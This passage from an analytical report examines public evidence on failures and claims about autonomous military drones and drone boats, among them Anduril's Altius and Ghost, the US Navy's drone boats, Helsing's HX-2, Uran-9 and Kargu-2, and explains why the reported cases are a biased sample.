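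Luckey's statement could be true even if the drones had a low hit rate. Suppose crews launched 100 drones and ten of them hit, each destroying an air defence system worth $30 million. The drones would have destroyed $300 million of equipment even though 90 per cent of them failed. Luckey's figure measures the value of what the drones destroyed, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many drones a commander would need for one target.

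The Ukrainian Navy seems to have had a better experience. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more Altius drones to Ukraine for use in the Black Sea. The British defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction with them". A navy attacking ships may face different jamming from soldiers on a land front, and the later drones may have carried better software. But the British government, which relayed the praise, had arranged the deal itself and gave no figures.

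Jamming was probably the main cause of the early failures. The public accounts don't show whether the drones failed to navigate, stay in contact with their operators or track their targets, and Anduril would have to fix each problem differently.

### Two crashes and a purchase

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could take flight and carry out surveillance. Reuters, citing an Air Force test summary, reported that the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth soon afterwards in a separate test. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed the demonstration but said nothing more about it.

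Anduril called the incidents Reuters found "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. It didn't say how those flights ended, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Without the number of failures, a buyer can't use the hours flown to work out how often Altius failed.

According to Chomsky, Anduril's blog post also described a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously during checks at a separate site. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and an Altius flew successfully two days later. That fault doesn't explain why two drones fell at Eglin. A broken wing, a failed motor or faulty flight software could each have caused those crashes. Both drones apparently fell before they could search for anything, so the crashes are evidence about basic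 flight, not about finding targets.

On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, under a contract for "testing, training and supportability". The timing looks worse than it is, because officials spend months preparing such contracts and drones bought partly for testing don't have to be perfect. Still, the results of that day's flights could hardly have influenced the decision. If the programme office had made part of the order depend on the demonstration, it could have waited for an explanation.

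### A perfect score in Taiwan

Taiwan's army told Reuters in 2025 that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year, but declined to comment on their performance. In June 2026, its soldiers fired the Altius-600M at targets at sea for the first time, and the military announced a hit rate of 100 per cent. The broadcaster FTV News (2026) reported that the army had fired "more than a dozen rounds" and had bought 291 of the drones. It also said the result dispelled rumours about poor accuracy in Ukraine.

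*Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026) describes at least three launchers with four Altius drones each, which is roughly consistent with the number of shots. If the army fired 13 and all of them hit, the result supports a true hit rate of at least 79 per cent in those conditions. That is far better than 10 to 15 per cent, and luck can't explain the gap.

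The test conditions can explain why the Taiwanese result differs from Ukrainian soldiers' accounts of the drone. Yu (2026), in *Altius-600M Drone Hits 100% Accuracy in First Maritime Target Shoot*, describes soldiers who put the drone into a holding pattern, searched for the target, identified it and attacked after receiving a firing order. Yu doesn't mention any jamming. A few days later, the army's commander said that attacks at night and beyond visual range would come in the second half of the year, according to *模擬台海地獄景象 陸軍下半年無人機「視距外攻擊」演練* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The June firing therefore probably took place in daylight and fairly close to the crews, and it can't show that the Ukrainian soldiers were wrong about how the drone behaved under Russian jamming.

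The army's definition of a hit is also unclear. On the day of the first shots, Taiwanese units fired several kinds of drone at two sites. 自由時報's *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊* (2026) reported that some munitions missed or failed to explode. These may all have been other models. Alternatively, the army may have counted a drone as a hit if it struck its target, even without exploding, which would be a fair test of guidance but not of the whole weapon.

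In September an Altius-600M hit a target ship during a three-day exercise that Taiwan's president attended. 莊 (2026) reports the hit in *賴清德視導九鵬三軍聯合實彈射擊 首納攻擊無人機驗證* but does not give the number of shots.

None of this tests autonomous attack, because people chose the target and ordered the strike. A US Army exercise with the larger Altius-700 comes closer. Cenciotti (2026), in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700*, writes that a helicopter crew used the drone to find a target autonomously, pass the data to other aircraft and strike. A buyer could start from that mission and ask how many times the crew tried it, how many other objects were in the area and who approved the attack.

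### Anduril's other incidents

Several of Anduril's other reported failures provide little or no evidence about autonomy. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. The Fury, a large drone that Anduril is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, damaged its engine in a ground run. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* attributes the damage to a nail. Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, crashed in a test and started a fire that burned 22 acres, but this doesn't show that it chose the wrong target. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* also covers the incident.

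Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian electronic warfare frustrated the soldiers who used them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could ruin a flight plan. A drone that follows a planned route by itself has to know where it is, so losing navigation defeats the autonomous function even if the route-following software has no errors. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time, and that the redesigned Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, showed that the company had learned from them.

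Anduril supports this with figures from the US Army. According to the company's post, one brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and "performed 300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. The hours suggest the aircraft was reliable enough for soldiers to keep using it. The percentage is harder to interpret because the post, as Chomsky summarises it, doesn't define effectiveness. The comparison is also between soldiers who had a reconnaissance drone and soldiers who lacked this one, so much of the advantage might come from having a camera in the air, regardless of who or what was flying it. An Army spokesman gave a more useful account. He praised the aircraft's performance in heat, in cold and at altitude, but warned about power management in extreme cold.

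### The US Navy's drone boats

Anduril also sells Lattice, software that lets vehicles from different makers work together with little human control. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on it. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, which left them drifting among other vessels. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, military personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

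Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril attributed the problem to a software fault, which it said it fixed before testing resumed. It also said large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

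Under that explanation, the fault was in the connection between products. The boats' engines and Lattice's route planning may each have worked, but the combination did not, and a buyer who had tested each part separately could have missed the fault. If one bad configuration stopped all the boats, the exercise revealed only one fault, and the number of boats that stopped is weak evidence of how many would fail in the next exercise, which could be none or 30.

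Idling was also someone's choice about how to handle failure. Stopping in response to confusing commands is safer than speeding up, but a stationary boat in the dark is an obstacle. Another test two months later showed how this can go wrong.

Reuters reported on that test in August 2025. The Pentagon had intended the July test, off California, to showcase its best drone boats, which came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other company's boat struck its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks before, a BlackSea drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

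A person familiar with both accidents told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human error caused them, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind its product. The pause shows that officials wanted answers from L3Harris, but it does not establish that the company's software caused either accident.

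Of the public cases, the collision looks most like failed autonomy, since avoiding a stationary boat in daylight is a basic task for any vessel described as self-driving. Investigators would still need to know whether the moving boat failed to detect the other one, detected it and chose a bad course, or was following an operator's command. The capsizing suggests a missing safety rule that a boat under tow should ignore commands to accelerate. Testers who score only missions at sea would not check for this.

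A year later, on 12 July 2026, three of Saronic's Corsair boats hit a ship and submarine maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). The article describes the strike as the first known American use of sea drones in combat. The strike suggests that the boats can cross open water and reach a target. It provides little evidence about the problem seen in California, because the target was stationary and the boats were meant to hit it. An analyst would also want to know how many boats set out and how much of the way a person steered them.

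### Virtus and HX-2

Two German companies, Stark and Helsing, sell attack drones to the same European armies, and poor results for both became public shortly before or during large orders. The Financial Times reported that one drone's battery caught fire during the 2025 trials in which Stark's Virtus missed on all four attempts. Stark replied, as Anduril had, that crashes are a normal part of testing and development. Four misses aren't enough to identify a cause, since a drone can miss because it lost control, its camera lost the target or its operator aimed badly. A battery fire is a mechanical fault regardless of why the drone missed.

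When Helsing launched the HX-2 in December 2024, it said that the drone's onboard software made it immune to electronic warfare, because it could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection. It also said that a human would stay in or on the loop for critical decisions. A tester can check whether the drone works without a continuous connection by jamming the link and counting how often it still finds, re-identifies and attacks its target.

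The report that the HX-2 succeeded in five of 14 Ukrainian deployments has less support from established news organisations than the figure for the Virtus. In early 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on a German defence ministry presentation, that the drones had trouble taking off at the front and lacked some of the AI components that Helsing had promoted. Helsing objected that 14 flights were too few to judge by, and the drones later did much better in Lithuania.

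If the Bloomberg account is right, a low hit rate in Ukraine would be very weak evidence about Helsing's target recognition, because some drones never got far enough to use it and others didn't have all of it on board. The account would still count against the company's claim, because soldiers who had paid for a drone that jamming wouldn't affect would have received one without the parts meant to make that possible. Helsing might have planned to add those parts in a later version, in which case its statement described the product it was developing and not the one it had delivered.

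A breakdown by stage would settle much of this argument. For example, four of the 14 drones might have failed at launch, three might have lost their links and never recovered, and two might have attacked the wrong spot, leaving five hits. The launch failures would then call for a better catapult or more practice, and the two bad attacks for better recognition software. The three lost links would directly contradict the claim of immunity. The reported totals, five out of 14 here and 15 out of 17 in the Lithuanian result, don't show at which stage the drones failed.

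Both drones have since passed German tests with live warheads, so Stark and Helsing may well have fixed their early faults. Publishing the number of shots, and how many took place under jamming, would let other European buyers judge how fully those faults were fixed.

### Uran-9 in Syria

Public disputes of this kind predate the current drone companies. The Uran-9 is a Russian tracked vehicle armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its promoters presented it as a robot that could scout and give fire support with its operators up to about three kilometres away. In May 2018, a Russian deputy defence minister said the military had tried it in Syria.

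Soon afterwards, a researcher from one of the defence ministry's own institutes described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators could control the vehicle from no more than about 300 to 500 metres away when it was among buildings. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once, the running gear was unreliable, and the vehicle couldn't fire accurately while moving. Its sensors were poor at finding targets more than about two kilometres away.

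The two long losses of control were far more serious than the 17 short ones, which together lasted no more than 17 minutes. A vehicle left uncontrolled near the enemy for an hour and a half is likely to be captured or destroyed. A report that gave only the total of 19 losses would have obscured this difference.

Most of these faults were in communications and mechanics. The Uran-9 depended on its crew for nearly everything that mattered in a fight, so it could not fight when buildings blocked its radio signal. More autonomy might have helped it drive back to cover, but would not have fixed the cannon. The developers later said they had corrected the faults, and Russia adopted the vehicle in 2019. Outsiders have no comparable results for the corrected version.

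This case is unusually detailed because a government researcher criticised his own country's equipment in a talk. Foreign commentators had been warning about Russian robot tanks, but the talk showed that the vehicle was much less capable than its publicity suggested.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM has advertised that its small attack drone, the Kargu-2, can operate autonomously or under manual control, with onboard image processing and machine learning. Outsiders can't establish which mode the soldiers were using.

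In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked Khalifa Haftar's troops in Libya the year before, as they retreated from forces loyal to the government in Tripoli. The panel said that the operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, and described the capability as "fire, forget and find".

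Many news articles then reported that, for the first time, a robot had killed people without a human command. The panel's report described how the weapon could work, but it didn't identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or confirm that one had killed anybody. STM's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the company's advertising, though "autonomously" might have referred only to flying and following a target.

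Investigators can't resolve the dispute from wreckage or ground video, because both would look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. They would need the drone's internal record, the operator's commands and the settings before launch, but a munition usually destroys its own copy of this data when it explodes. Unless a state keeps and releases those records, it can falsely deny an autonomous attack or let a rival wrongly believe that one took place.

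The Kargu-2 case is therefore better classed as an unverified claim than as a failure, because the drone may have worked exactly as STM intended. A buyer who wanted to know whether it had ever attacked without human approval would learn more from spending an hour with a test unit and its settings menu than from reading everything published about Libya.

### Why these cases are a biased sample

These cases don't show how often autonomous weapons fail, because the public mostly hears about failures that somebody leaks and successes that somebody wants to advertise. Armies keep most other results secret. Taiwan's army gave Reuters no comment on the performance of its drones in 2025 but announced a perfect score in 2026. The drones were new in 2025, so the army may have had nothing to report, but bad early results could also explain its silence.

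Leaks also depend on how much attention a company gets from the press. Anduril is large, famous and controversial, so reporters look for people who will talk about it. In *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the bad publicity on established contractors who were "fighting dirty" to hold back a newcomer. Rivals may have encouraged some of the stories, which would help explain why the public heard about Anduril's crashes and not another company's, but that would not make the Air Force's test summary less accurate. Anduril has itself confirmed the incidents with the towed boats and the spinning Ghost X.

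This bias makes comparisons between companies or countries unreliable. Chinese manufacturers sell many military drones but are absent from this section, probably because their engineers and customers have fewer chances to speak to journalists. An army that chose the product with the fewest negative news reports might be choosing the most secretive supplier.

Even for one company, the number of published failures is a poor guide to the failure rate. Anduril says that it runs thousands of tests a year. If it ran 3,000 and reporters learned of six failures, the published failures would be 0.2 per cent of its tests. The real failure rate must be much higher, because the company admits in its own post that "we do fail … a lot". The small number of stories is therefore not evidence that its systems are reliable, and readers can't assume that the reported failures are typical of its tests.

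Averaging the leaked misses in Ukraine with the advertised hits in Taiwan would not cancel out the two kinds of bias, and the result would not describe the drone's performance anywhere it will be used. The cases are more useful for finding questions to ask. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a fault can happen, so a buyer of any drone boat can now ask what it does when the boat ahead stalls.

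### Failure as a method of development

The companies' main defence is that engineers learn from failed tests. In its post, Anduril says that more than 200 engineers run its tests at six sites, and compares its setbacks to a Starship rocket "blowing up on launch". The newsletter Defense Tech Signals makes a similar point about the same incidents: "Test failures aren't disqualifying; they're part of the process." Albergotti thinks that if the worst criticism of Anduril is that its products sometimes fail in testing, the company is doing very well.

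The argument is sound but incomplete. A company that never sees a failure is probably running easy tests. If governments cancelled orders after every crash, vendors would avoid strong winds, jamming and difficult targets, and soldiers would discover the faults instead. Companies also deserve some credit for being open about failures. When Anduril's new Omen drone crashed in 2025, the company posted the video itself with the caption "developmental learnings".

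A crash during development and a crash after delivery are different evidence, even if the engineers learn the same amount from both. The nail in the Fury's engine damaged an aircraft that Anduril was still developing. Ukraine had received Altius about two years before the crashes at Eglin, and Anduril was calling it battle-ready. Soldiers who launch a drone at a real target aren't taking part in a test programme unless they have been told so. Reuters mostly criticised this gap between what Anduril said about readiness and how some of its drones performed.

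Companies can reduce the confusion by naming the version they consider ready, with a date. A vendor could then no longer advertise a product as combat-proven and call it experimental after an accident. Failures of the named version would count against the claim, while failures of earlier versions would count as development.

A claim that a fault has been fixed also needs its own evidence. Anduril's statement that Altius "flew successfully" two days after a fix describes a single flight, which is compatible with almost any success rate. There is better evidence for changes to Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone. Fortune (2025) reports that it passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024 after eight months of changes. The customer set the relevant test condition and decided whether the drone had passed. Shield AI's later figures, more than 35 missions and 200 identified targets in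 2025, come from the company and leave out any failed missions or misidentified objects.

According to Chomsky, Anduril also argues that a weapon that is 85 per cent right is worth far more now than a perfect one that comes too late. Many commanders would agree, but they would first need to know what the 85 per cent refers to. A drone that hits 85 per cent of its targets is an excellent weapon, but the figure could also mean that the drone performs 85 per cent of its functions, and the missing ones might include the one that lets it work under jamming.

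Governments have kept buying despite the bad publicity. Anduril won its biggest contract yet in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and it expects revenue of $4.3 billion for the year, about twice the 2025 figure. Officials may have seen test results that justify their confidence. They may also have decided that a company which fixes faults quickly is a good investment even if its current products disappoint. The second reason is legitimate, but it concerns the company's future, and the soldiers who receive this year's drones need an accurate account of what those drones can do.

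### The cases compared

The table separates the claim from the public evidence, and gives the most likely cause where the evidence supports one.

| Case | Claim | Public evidence | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altius, Ukraine, 2023–24 | Battle-ready; destroyed very valuable Russian targets | Reported crashes and misses; SBU reportedly stopped using it in 2024; no count of launches | Probably communications and navigation under jamming; other faults possible |
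| Altius, Eglin, 2025 | Can launch from the air and carry out surveillance | Two crashes in separate tests | Not public; the drones failed in basic flight |
| Altius-600M, Taiwan, 2026 | 100 per cent hit rate at sea | More than a dozen shots; soldiers identified the target and received a firing order | No failure reported for Altius; not a test of autonomous attack |
| Ghost, Ukraine, from 2022 | Reconnaissance in combat | About 40 sent; soldiers reported trouble with jamming | Communications and navigation |
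| Ghost X, Germany, 2025 | Reliable reconnaissance | One filmed crash; many successful flights, by the company's count | Mechanical (rotor) |
| Fury and Anvil tests, 2025 | Autonomous combat aircraft; drone interceptor | Engine damage on the ground; a crash and a 22-acre fire | Mechanical for Fury; not established for Anvil; no sign of bad target selection |
| Boats running Lattice, May 2025 | Many boats can work together with little human control | More than a dozen of 30 boats went into idle | Software configuration and integration |
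| Saronic and BlackSea collision, July 2025 | Boats can operate without a crew | One boat stalled and another ran over it | Software and human error; possibly failed obstacle avoidance |
| BlackSea towing accident, 2025 | As above | The towed boat accelerated and capsized a support boat | Software and human error; missing safeguard |
| Virtus, 2025 | Precise attack drone | No hits in four attempts; one battery fire | Not established for the misses; mechanical for the fire |
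| HX-2, Ukraine and Lithuania | Attacks without a data link; immune to jamming | Five of 14 in Ukraine; 15 of 17 in Lithuania | Reported launch problems and missing AI components in Ukraine; disputed by Helsing |
| Uran-9, Syria, 2018 | Remote scouting and fire support from kilometres away | Control range of 300 to 500 metres among buildings; 19 losses of control | Communications, sensors and mechanics |
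| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Can operate autonomously or manually | UN panel described an autonomous capability; no confirmed autonomous attack | No failure shown; autonomy in use never verified |
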